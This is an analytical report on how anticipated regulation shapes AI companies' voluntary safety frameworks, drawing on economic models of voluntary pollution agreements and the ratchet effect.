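# How anticipated regulation shapes voluntary AI safety frameworks

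## What are voluntary AI safety frameworks, and which laws do their authors expect?

A voluntary AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out, without any legal duty to do so, how it will assess and limit severe risks from its own models. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and the risks they address are on the scale of a biological attack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such document in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and first proposed the idea, counted twelve companies with a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

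Lawyers call a code or pledge of this kind soft law, because a company faces no legal penalty for breaking it. Hard law is binding and carries a penalty. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since adopted hard law on the same subject, and Congress is discussing more. Companies have therefore been writing and revising their own rules while legislators were working on binding ones.

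### What a framework contains

In most frameworks, the company's central promise is to apply safeguards it described beforehand if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this an if-then commitment in the *International AI Safety Report*. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm counts as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High"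 threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice, defined as anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat.

To find out whether a model has reached this threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, since refusals would hide what the model can do. The tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the release of the agent, and include tasks such as fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies by outside evaluators.

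A model that crosses the "High" threshold triggers two requirements. OpenAI must have security controls that meet its "High" standard and protect, among other things, the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Before releasing the model to outside users, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring use and cutting off offenders, or restricting access to people it trusts. The panel reviews the evidence that these measures work and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model reaches the next threshold, "Critical", if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent or could carry out the whole engineering process without human help. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified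 adequate safeguards.

The promise allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model of similar ability without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Other companies' documents share much of this structure. In METR's comparison, all twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for amendment, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Somewhat fewer set conditions for halting a release (nine) or halting development (eight). METR counted only whether an element was present, so firm and loose commitments count equally.

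### The main pledges and the main laws

Five voluntary instruments matter most.

- July 2023, the White House commitments. Seven American companies pledged to have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders, and to protect unreleased weights. They intended the pledges to last until regulation covered much the same ground.
- September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023 and version 3.3 to 26 May 2026.
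- December 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) issued a trial version on 18 December, and version 2 followed in April 2025.
- May 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The version history in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) runs from 17 May 2024 to version 3.1, of 17 April 2026.
- May 2024, the Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies, later twenty, pledged at a summit in South Korea to publish frameworks, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Eight of the twenty never published one, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point out.

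The laws came later, and some are not yet in force.

- The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the start of fines. A Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the detail.
- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.
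- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It contains nearly the same duty, and developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. New York has already opened registration, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 and, according to The Paypers, due to take effect at the start of 2027. It adds yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such duty in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
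- Three federal proposals, none of them law on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act.

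Soft and hard law overlap. Signing the EU's Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the Act's binding duties, while companies that don't sign must show this by other means. Some companies now keep one document for legal compliance and another for voluntary practices. In May 2026, OpenAI published a compliance framework that explains how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU Code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

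The laws also cover different companies. SB 53 requires a framework from developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. The EU's stricter duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of that, and EU officials can also apply them to individual smaller models. The EU rules cover more kinds of risk too, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

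### What companies could expect

The laws that passed are an imperfect guide to the laws companies expected. A company drafting a framework responds to the regulatory threat, which is its own estimate of how likely a binding rule is and how much the rule would cost. Companies seldom publish this estimate, so outsiders have to infer it from events, which have pushed it both up and down.

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of an anticipated law that never took effect. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to pay for an outside audit every year. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The bill's main tier began at models that cost $100 million to train, so the maximum first fine in that tier would have been at least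 $10 million. SB 53, which replaced the bill a year later, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A company revising its framework in the summer of 2024 could therefore expect a much more expensive law than the one California eventually passed.

The US federal government, by contrast, has mostly tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them and dropped it, and that December President Trump ordered a task force created to challenge such laws in court. Developers might hope for federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Zhang and colleagues doubt that an executive order can do this without an act of Congress, so state regulation remained a real possibility throughout.

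In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House, until then hostile to regulation, briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release. The order that came out in June was voluntary, CSIS reports, but that same month the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos. By the summer, a company that had put the chance of federal intervention near zero in March had reason to raise that estimate.

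### How to judge a framework's text

This report uses three terms to assess whether such expectations made the frameworks better or worse. A framework is *stricter* if it requires more of the company than the company would have promised if it had expected no law, and *weaker* if it requires less. It is *self-serving* if the company shaped it to influence the expected law in its own favour.

A company can make its framework stricter out of self-interest. Suppose it has already paid for excellent security. It might write a high security standard into its framework in the hope that legislators will copy the standard and impose the cost on competitors. The commitment would be real even though it also gave the company an advantage. It is hard to tell from a framework's text whether a company has this motive. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends very strong security for a model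 that could do all the work of one of Google's AI research teams, and adds that the whole field must adopt it. This is sensible because the danger is shared and a thief will go to the least protected copy, but a company that wanted a rule to bind its rivals would write the same thing.

Readers can compare frameworks across companies and dates by the range of risks they cover, their level of safeguards, how precisely they are worded, and how easily they can be amended.

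The simplest feature of a framework to check is which risks it covers. OpenAI tracks three categories of risk. Google covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for automated AI research and models that escape human control. Cohere's framework is different in character and concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. A framework that lists more risks is not necessarily more demanding. Google, for example, describes its threshold for manipulation as exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

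The level of safeguards is the amount of protection that a threshold calls for. Google uses a scale of security levels from the research institute RAND. It recommends level 2, plus extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals, for a model that helps people with limited or moderate resources build weapons of mass destruction. It recommends level 4 for a model that could replace a research team. These are only recommendations, and Google may accept less if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models. Both Google and OpenAI tie their level partly to what competitors do, but only OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than theirs.

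Vague wording can cancel out both a broad scope and a high level. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and its own panel and leadership decide what is sufficient. xAI sets numerical thresholds on public tests but introduces them as measures that it "may utilize". Bengio and colleagues observe that frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use. Vagueness is attractive to companies because outsiders can catch them breaking only precise promises. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy had run out. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed and poorer tests. That explanation is reasonable, but a longer interval is also easier to comply with.

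Finally, a company can change its voluntary framework whenever it likes, and small edits can matter. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its security standard for more dangerous models, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic has issued eight versions of its framework, including a complete rewrite in February 2026.

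OpenAI reached a similar point in 2026. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must stop development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company that revises a rule just as it begins to constrain them may be fixing a rule that experience has shown to be outdated, or relaxing one that has become burdensome. Only a comparison of the old and new wording can show which, and even that may be inconclusive.

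All four features concern what companies write, but a strict framework protects people only if the company follows it. Outsiders know little about whether companies do. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of compliance, partly because no standard audit exists.

### The missing comparison

The main difficulty is that nobody can observe the framework a company would have written if it had expected no law. That framework is the baseline for calling the actual one "stricter" or "weaker". The previous version can't serve as the baseline, because the company also wrote it with some law in view. A new version can be looser than the previous one and still stricter than the baseline.

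Looking at the earliest frameworks does not help much either, because developers have expected regulation from the start. When Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, the EU was already trying to adapt its AI Act to generative models, OpenAI was calling for governments to license powerful models, and the British government was preparing an international summit on AI safety.

The timing of a change to a safety framework is not enough to show that regulation caused it. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published its Code of Practice, which lists manipulation among four risks that call for special attention. The law may have prompted the change, but models were also becoming more persuasive and researchers were studying the problem, so Google could have acted for those reasons. In April 2025,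 while the Code was being prepared, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that the problem needed solutions elsewhere and did not fit its definition of severe harm. Both companies later signed the Code. They made opposite changes despite facing the same legal prospect, so the difference comes at least partly from within the companies.

Comparing developers that a law covers with developers that it exempts has a related problem. A company with revenue under $500 million is exempt from SB 53's framework requirement, but it probably also has less capable models and fewer safety staff, and attracts less political attention. If its framework is thinner, any of these differences could be the cause.

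Voluntary frameworks also influence laws. CSIS says the laws and the companies' frameworks evolved together between 2023 and 2025, with many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups involved in California and in Brussels. When a framework and a statute resemble each other, the company may have anticipated the law, the legislators may have copied the company, or both may have listened to the same advisers. The order of publication is weak evidence of which happened, because drafts circulate long before anyone signs them.

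The remaining evidence is indirect. One can check whether the wording of frameworks changed when the threat of law changed sharply but the technology and the competition did not. Such moments are rare in AI, where new models often change both. Older industries offer more examples. Chemical manufacturers, banks and internet companies have all written voluntary codes with possible legislation in mind, and in some cases similar firms were not equally likely to face a law.

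## Why would a company promise more because a law might come?

Economists studying pollution in the 1990s worked out a basic answer, which is that a firm will pay for a voluntary cut in pollution if it costs less than the law the firm would otherwise expect. Governments, especially in Europe, had begun to accept voluntary cuts in place of binding rules, and economists wanted to know why firms offered them and what the public gained.

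Most of these models assume that a firm has no reason to cut pollution other than the expected law, but cleaner production can also please customers, staff and investors. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) account for this by setting zero at the point where the firm has already made every cut that pays for itself. Anything above zero is then the effect of the expected law. A model therefore specifies what a firm would do without that law, a baseline that is missing for AI frameworks.

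### Bargaining over a voluntary cut

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) sets out the basic model. A regulator and a polluting firm negotiate over a voluntary cut in pollution. If they agree, the firm makes the cut and no law follows. If not, a law passes with a probability that both sides know.

The firm accepts a voluntary target if meeting it costs no more than the cost of the law times the probability that it passes. The regulator accepts if the target is worth at least the benefit of the law times that probability. The firm's condition sets the largest cut they could agree on, and the regulator's sets the smallest. Where they settle in between depends on who has more bargaining power.

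Suppose, as an invented example, that a voluntary cut of size *a* costs the firm *a*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A law would require a cut of 10. That cut would cost 10²/2 = 50 if made voluntarily, but 25% more, or 62.5, under the law, because the law is less flexible. The regulator values each unit of the cut at 1, so a cut of 6 is worth 6.

If the law has a 20% chance of passing, its expected cost to the firm is 0.2 × 62.5 = 12.5. The firm accepts any cut for which *a*²/2 is at most 12.5, so *a* can be at most 5. The regulator could expect a cut of 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it refused to negotiate, so it accepts any cut of 2 or more. The agreed cut therefore lies between 2 and 5. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

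| Chance of a law | Expected cost of the law to the firm | Smallest cut the regulator accepts | Largest cut the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 31.25 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 80% | 50 | 8 | 10 |

Bargaining power makes a large difference when a law is unlikely. In the first row, the firm would make a cut of 2, at a cost of 2, if it had all the power, and a cut of 5, at a cost of 12.5, if the regulator had it all.

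The two sides can find a deal in every row, for two reasons. First, the law costs more than the same cut made voluntarily, so avoiding it creates a saving they can share. Second, and more important here, the cost of cuts rises steeply, so a moderate cut is cheaper for the firm than a gamble between no cut and a very expensive one. At a 20% chance of a law, the firm would accept a cut of up to 4.5 even without the law's extra 25% cost. Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm, a deal that benefits both sides always exists.

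The threat raises the cut above zero, but a weak threat produces a much smaller cut than the law would. At a 20% chance, even a regulator with all the bargaining power gets only half the cut that the law would require. In the table, the voluntary cut matches the law only when the chance is 80% and the regulator has all the bargaining power. Segerson and Miceli similarly conclude that a likelier law generally raises the agreed cut, and that a sufficiently likely one can, but may not, produce the best level for society. Nentjes and de Vries (2011) point out in *On Coordination of Abatement in Voluntary Agreements* that no agreement will form if firms don't believe the threat at all, because it would save them nothing.

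A small cut can still be a reasonable deal for the public. A regulator who holds out for a law with a 20% chance of passing would get a cut of 10 if it passes and nothing if it fails, an average of 2. Judging a promise only against a law that was unlikely to pass would be misleading.

### Doing just enough to stop a campaign

A firm can make a law less likely by giving people less reason to fight for it. Segerson and Miceli leave this out by treating the probability of a law as fixed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) includes it in a model with no negotiation.

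First, the firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers, who dislike pollution, then decide whether to campaign for a law. A campaign takes a lot of effort because people have to inform themselves, organise and agree on a strategy before they can lobby. If they go ahead, they and the firms put pressure on the government, and the balance of pressure determines how much more the firms must cut. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

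Consumers campaign only if they expect to gain more than the campaign costs. A voluntary cut leaves them less to gain, so the firms can prevent a campaign by cutting just enough.

*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) later used a simplified version in which a campaign group wins the law with a fixed probability. Suppose the law requires a cut of 10, as in the earlier example, and a campaign costs the group 2 and has a 50% chance of success. If the firms cut 6 by themselves, the law would add only 4. The group's expected gain from a campaign would then be 2, which only equals the campaign's cost, so it has no reason to campaign. The firms make the cut because it costs them 18, while the expected cost of the law is 31.25. They gain nothing by cutting more, and if they cut less, the campaign goes ahead anyway and the money they spent is wasted.

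The result changes with the cost of the campaign. If it costs 5 or more, the group won't campaign even if the firms cut nothing, so the firms cut nothing. If it costs only 1, the firms would have to cut 8 to stop it. That would cost them 32, slightly more than the expected cost of the law, so they again cut nothing and risk the law being passed. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that public funding for campaigners could leave both sides worse off, because firms may abandon their voluntary efforts if campaigning becomes too easy.

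Under certain conditions in the model, both sides gain when the firms forestall a campaign, since neither has to pay for a political fight. But lobbying by both sides would have produced a weaker rule than is best for society, and the voluntary cut may be weaker still. The model also assumes that voluntary measures reduce demand for a law, which other researchers have tested in experiments.

### Toxic releases and conservation groups

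Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on American factories' releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which were unregulated at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. If the theory is right, releases should have been lower where the threat of a law was greater.

Maxwell and colleagues compared US states over those six years, adjusting for the value of goods shipped by the main industries that emitted the chemicals. They measured the threat by the number of conservation group members per head, because a state with many members already has people who can run a campaign. But heavy pollution may itself lead people to join such groups, so they used two-stage least squares, which first predicts membership from other characteristics of a state and then relates releases to the predicted membership.

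States with higher predicted membership had lower releases. Releases per dollar of goods also became more similar across states, and fell in every state except Montana.

This supports the theory, but only indirectly. The threat of regulation may account for only part of the 40% fall. Federal law made companies disclose their toxic releases from 1987, just as the data begin. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that disclosure made campaigns easier and so increased the threat of regulation, but it may also have embarrassed companies in front of customers and neighbours. Conservation group members are customers and neighbours too, and can put pressure on a factory even when no law is in prospect. The test is therefore better evidence that public pressure reduces pollution than that the threat of law does.

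### When a likelier law buys less

Many economists have concluded that companies make better promises when the threat of regulation is stronger. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong threat. Lyon and Maxwell show that this is not always true.

The next table applies Lyon and Maxwell's rule to the costs in the earlier example. A campaign still costs the group 1, but its chance of success now varies.

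| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Cut needed to stop it | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of the law | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.4 | Cut 3.3 |
| 40% | 7.5 | 28.1 | 25 | Nothing |
| 90% | 8.9 | 39.5 | 56.3 | Cut 8.9 |

As the chance of a law rises from 15% to 40%, the voluntary cut falls from 3.3 to nothing. At 15%, the group has little hope of getting a law, so a small cut is enough to discourage it. At 40%, discouraging it would take a larger cut, and the law is still more likely to fail than to pass, so the firms prefer to risk the law. At 90%, the law is nearly certain, and the firms would rather cut 8.9 voluntarily than be legally required to cut 10.

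This cannot happen in Segerson and Miceli's model, where the regulator gives up the law in exchange for the cut, so even a modest offer can benefit the firm. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, nobody offers the firms anything in return, and a cut that fails to stop the campaign is wasted. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue slowly gaining political support might produce an early burst of voluntary action, then a quiet period, then a second burst. If they are right, a drop in companies' promises does not prove that the threat of law has receded.

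Firms may also be unsure how much a campaign would cost. Lyon and Maxwell simulated this with a law that would require a cut of 0.5 units and a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time. In one case, where a campaign cost 0.17 on average, firms that were almost certain of the cost voluntarily cut 0.32. When the cost was about equally likely to be 0.12, 0.17 or 0.22, they cut 0.37, enough to stop even the cheapest campaign.

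In another case, the average cost of a campaign was only 0.05, and greater uncertainty reduced the voluntary cut from 0.45 to 0.39. The cheapest campaign now cost nothing, so firms could stop it only by doing everything the law would require. Instead, they cut just enough to stop the most expensive one.

Uncertainty of the first kind could explain why firms sometimes act when a law seems remote. Lyon and Maxwell give the example of American companies that were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in 2004, although the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. AI companies that publish frameworks under a government hostile to regulation may be making a similar calculation, though we can't tell from the model whether they are.

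### When the regulator may settle for a voluntary agreement

Voluntary action can also leave the public worse off. Fleckinger and Glachant found this in a model that combines two steps earlier models had mostly treated separately. The firm first cuts pollution on its own, and the regulator then tries to negotiate a further voluntary agreement. If the talks fail, the regulator asks the legislature for a law and can raise the law's chance of passing by working harder on the case, for instance by gathering evidence.

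The more the firm has already cut, the less a law would improve matters, so the regulator will put less effort into getting one. The early cut therefore makes a law less likely, which weakens the regulator's position in the talks.

In the earlier example, a 50% chance of a law let a tough regulator obtain a cut of 7.9. Suppose the firm first cuts 2 on its own and the chance then drops to 30%. If talks fail, the firm has a 30% chance of paying 62.5 and a 70% chance of keeping its cut at 2, which costs 2. Its expected cost is about 20.2, so it will now accept a cut of at most 6.3. Acting first reduces the final cut by 1.6.

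A company promises more in anticipation of a law only when the regulator is a strong negotiator. If the regulator is weak, the company can already expect good terms and has no need to act early.

The result reverses if the regulator can't settle and can only seek a law. The firm then always makes an early cut, and the public gains because the cut stays in place if the law fails. Fleckinger and Glachant find that refusing all voluntary agreements would help if the regulator is a weak negotiator and do harm if it is a strong one.

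Their finding depends on how the regulator influences the legislature. If the regulator's effort affects only how strict the law will be, and not whether it passes, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare. The finding also depends on the order of events. Fleckinger and Glachant note that an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell gave the opposite result. In that model, the regulator tries for a law first and seeks an agreement only if that fails.

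Most of this work also assumes a regulator who wants the best outcome for the public. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, instead let the government and the legislature want different things. A government can then use an agreement to keep an issue away from the legislature, and Hansen could not rule out agreements that both raise industry's costs and reduce welfare. Glachant (2004) found that when polluters lobby the legislature and an agreement is hard to enforce, the agreement never reaches the best outcome, although it sometimes improves on the law that the lobbied legislature would pass.

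A good AI safety framework could therefore have a drawback that isn't apparent from its text. If officials conclude from it that a law would add little, they may push less hard for one and later accept weaker terms from the company.

### Companies that let others pay

The discussion so far has treated the firms as one, but each would prefer the others to pay for avoiding the law. Segerson and Miceli noted that this can make an agreement less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) analyzes what happens when the government sets a target for an industry and will tax every firm if the industry misses it.

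Their simplest example has two identical firms, each emitting 10 units and earning a profit of $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16. A tax of $4 per unit would lead each firm to emit 8 and leave each with $64 after tax. If both firms join a voluntary agreement, each emits 8 and earns $96. If only one joins, it has to reduce its emissions to 6 to meet the total target. It then earns $84, and the other firm still earns $100.

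Each firm would most like to stay out while the other joins. But if the other stays out, a firm does better to join and earn $84 than to pay the tax and earn $64. So one firm joins, the other free-rides, and the industry meets its target. Dawson and Segerson show that, more generally, usually only some firms take part, yet the agreement succeeds. This outcome is inefficient because one firm makes all the expensive cuts. Total profits before tax are $184, compared with $192 if both firms had cut equally.

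A stricter target makes the agreement less secure. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12, neither firm gains by joining alone, because it would earn $36, the same as under the tax. The agreement may then fail.

Dawson and Segerson assume that firms comply with the agreements they join. In *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) model members that can cheat and must pay for an independent body to monitor and penalise them. This cost prevents some agreements from forming. Those that do form have more members, because more firms must share the costs before joining is worthwhile. Such an agreement can be more efficient than a tax, but only if the independent body can monitor firms much better or impose heavier penalties than the government can.

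Firms may also disagree about how much to offer. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000), the firm most hostile to environmental controls largely determines the result of an industry's negotiations with the regulator.

AI companies face a harder version of the free-rider problem. In Dawson and Segerson's example, the firm that joins can make up for the other's pollution by cutting more of its own, but a developer with excellent security can't make up for a rival whose model weights are stolen. If one company's accident is enough to bring in a law for all, careful companies can't prevent that law on their own, so they have less reason to try. The Seoul signatories that never published a framework appear to be free-riding, though some of them may have seen no threat of regulation where they operate.

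### Voluntary commitments in an AI race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled pledges among AI developers in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies of those who do well. Developers in the model race in pairs for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or skips them and moves faster. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

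In the main example, unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development. If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk, both for each developer and for the group. If the risk is above about 78%, developers choose safety without pressure. Intervention is needed only between these two levels, where all developers would do better if everyone developed safely, but each is tempted to skip precautions.

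Punishing all unsafe development helps when risk is moderate, but when risk is low it can also discourage fast development, which is beneficial in the model. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues accept that this is difficult with a new technology, so they tested a voluntary alternative.

Two developers can agree to be safe, and a developer that breaks the agreement is slowed down as a penalty, but one that openly refuses to commit faces no penalty. When the risk is low, developers that refuse do best and become dominant. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers commit, keep their word, punish partners that break the agreement, and skip precautions when the other side refuses to commit. Unsafe development is then less common than with punishment alone, and the results are similar if an outside institution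 imposes the penalties. If punishing a partner slows both developers equally, some developers make commitments and break them.

A later overview of this research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), adds that regulation is less necessary when some developers have far more connections and influence than others.

Han and colleagues' case for voluntary commitments rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that somebody penalises broken promises. But AI companies can amend their frameworks at will, so the model is closer to a law that obliges a company to follow its own framework. The second is that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, which is why a 30% risk of disaster can be acceptable in the model. If the disaster were a biological attack that killed thousands of people, the range in which skipping precautions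 is best for everyone would be much smaller. The model also leaves out the prospect of a future law, so it can help explain why companies keep promises but not why they make them.

### Where AI differs from pollution

Four assumptions from pollution economics fail for AI frameworks.

In the pollution models, pollution cuts are measurable. A cut of 5 is half of a cut of 10, and an inspector can check it, but AI safety has no such unit. In the models of Maxwell and colleagues and of Lyon and Maxwell, a firm also can't undo its cut, for instance because it has built the cleaner process into its plant, whereas an AI company can rewrite its framework.

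If a firm can break its promise, the strictness of that promise depends less on the threat of a law. In the first example, a 20% chance of a law made the firm willing to spend up to 12.5, enough for a cut of 5. If the firm expects to have to keep its promise only one time in four, it could promise the full cut of 10, because that cut costs 50 and a quarter of 50 is 12.5. The promise would look as demanding as the law, even though the threat was weak. Damage to the firm's reputation would make breaking the promise less attractive, but only if outsiders noticed.

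The economic models also assume that firms know their costs. A manufacturer can get a price for a filter, but an AI company promises safeguards against abilities that AI models may not have yet. OpenAI's promise to stop development at its "Critical" threshold cost little while its models were far below that level, but could have become very expensive once Astra approached it in 2026. Regulators know even less about these costs and learn about them partly from what companies manage to do, which gives companies a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

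Finally, the models assume a fixed set of firms, often identical ones, but the set of AI developers keeps changing. A new developer can benefit from the restraint of earlier ones without promising anything, and a developer abroad may not be subject to the law the others fear. Developers also differ in how much a law would cost them. One that already has strong safeguards might welcome a law that raises its rivals' costs more than its own, and would then have no reason to make voluntary promises to avoid it.

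## Why might an expected law make promises weaker or more self-serving?

A company that voluntarily adopts a strong safeguard shows officials that the safeguard is feasible, and they may then require it. If the requirement would hurt the company, the company has a reason to promise less, which is known as the ratchet effect. But if the requirement would hurt competitors more, the company has a reason to promise more and to choose promises that would suit it if they became law. Companies also have a reason to choose their words carefully because courts read what they write.

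### Hiding what is possible

Economists first studied the ratchet effect in planned economies, where planners based a factory's next target partly on its current output. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the tradeoff a factory faces between a higher reward now and harder targets later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, added that planners usually can't commit to keeping the targets unchanged.

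In one model, a planner pays a factory by output over two periods and can change the terms in between. The planner doesn't know at first whether the factory is productive. The terms must be generous enough to keep an unproductive factory open, so a productive one makes a profit on them. Once the planner learns that the factory is productive, it tightens the terms until the profit disappears.

In an invented example, the planner pays 4 per unit and deducts a fixed charge of 2. Making *y* units costs an unproductive factory 2*y*² and a productive one *y*². The unproductive factory makes 1 unit and breaks even. The productive factory maximizes its profit at 2 units, earning 8 − 2 − 4 = 2. If it makes only 1 unit, it earns 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 but looks unproductive.

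A productive factory that shows its ability earns 2 in the first year and nothing in the second. If it hides its ability, it earns 1 in the first year and, if the terms stay the same, 2 in the second, so it hides its ability. If the planner could promise never to change the terms, the factory would earn 2 in both years by producing openly and would have no reason to hide.

Regulators are often in the planner's position, because they can raise a standard when they learn that companies could do more and lower it when they learn that companies can't meet it. As Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art*, the 1970 American law on car emissions required drastic cuts, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could suspend the standards for a year if carmakers could not meet them. A carmaker that showed a working device would have undermined the industry's case for a delay.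 Carmakers insisted that the standards were impossible to meet, but Amano and Ohashi (2018) recount in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* that a major manufacturer announced suitable technology just two months after the agency agreed to extend the deadlines.

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) describes a 1988 model by the economist Dennis Yao, in which the regulator can't commit to a standard and doesn't know how much the industry could innovate. In that model, an industry that chooses its research jointly has a reason to do too little of it.

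Companies have reason to hold back jointly, because one that breaks ranks can show that the others could do more. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to restrain competition in pollution-control equipment, partly by agreeing to share patents. The two sides settled. Outsiders can also show what is possible. Catalyst manufacturers, not the carmakers, led the development of the three-way catalytic converter, which could meet the toughest standards in the 1970 law.

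A firm that holds back is also betting that the government will relent. Kleit (1988), *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, models an agency that always wants to enforce its standard and a firm that is unsure whether the president will overrule the agency. The firm would make no early investment if it were certain of relief, but would invest as much as society would want if it were certain of enforcement. Carmakers won some delays in the 1970s but eventually installed the required equipment.

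An AI company could hold back by not developing a safeguard, or by using one without promising it in its framework. The framework would look equally weak to outsiders in both cases, but people would be less safe only in the first.

### Japanese televisions

Under Japan's Top Runner programme, officials generally set the minimum efficiency for a later target year at the level of the most efficient appliance already on sale. Television makers therefore knew that an efficient new model could tighten the rule for everyone.

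Amano and Ohashi studied a standard that officials set around February 2009 and enforced from April 2012. They estimated what it cost firms to launch different product models and simulated what the firms would have launched under other rules. They found that firms commonly kept efficiency down to obtain a looser standard, but found no sign that any firm had an incentive to raise efficiency to burden its rivals.

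The average television reached 74.5% of the target efficiency in 2008 and 140.2% in 2011. Amano and Ohashi warn against taking such jumps as evidence that the standard sped up innovation, since firms may have been delaying products they could already make. Technology was also improving quickly. Nobody can observe the televisions that firms chose not to launch, so the finding depends on the model being right.

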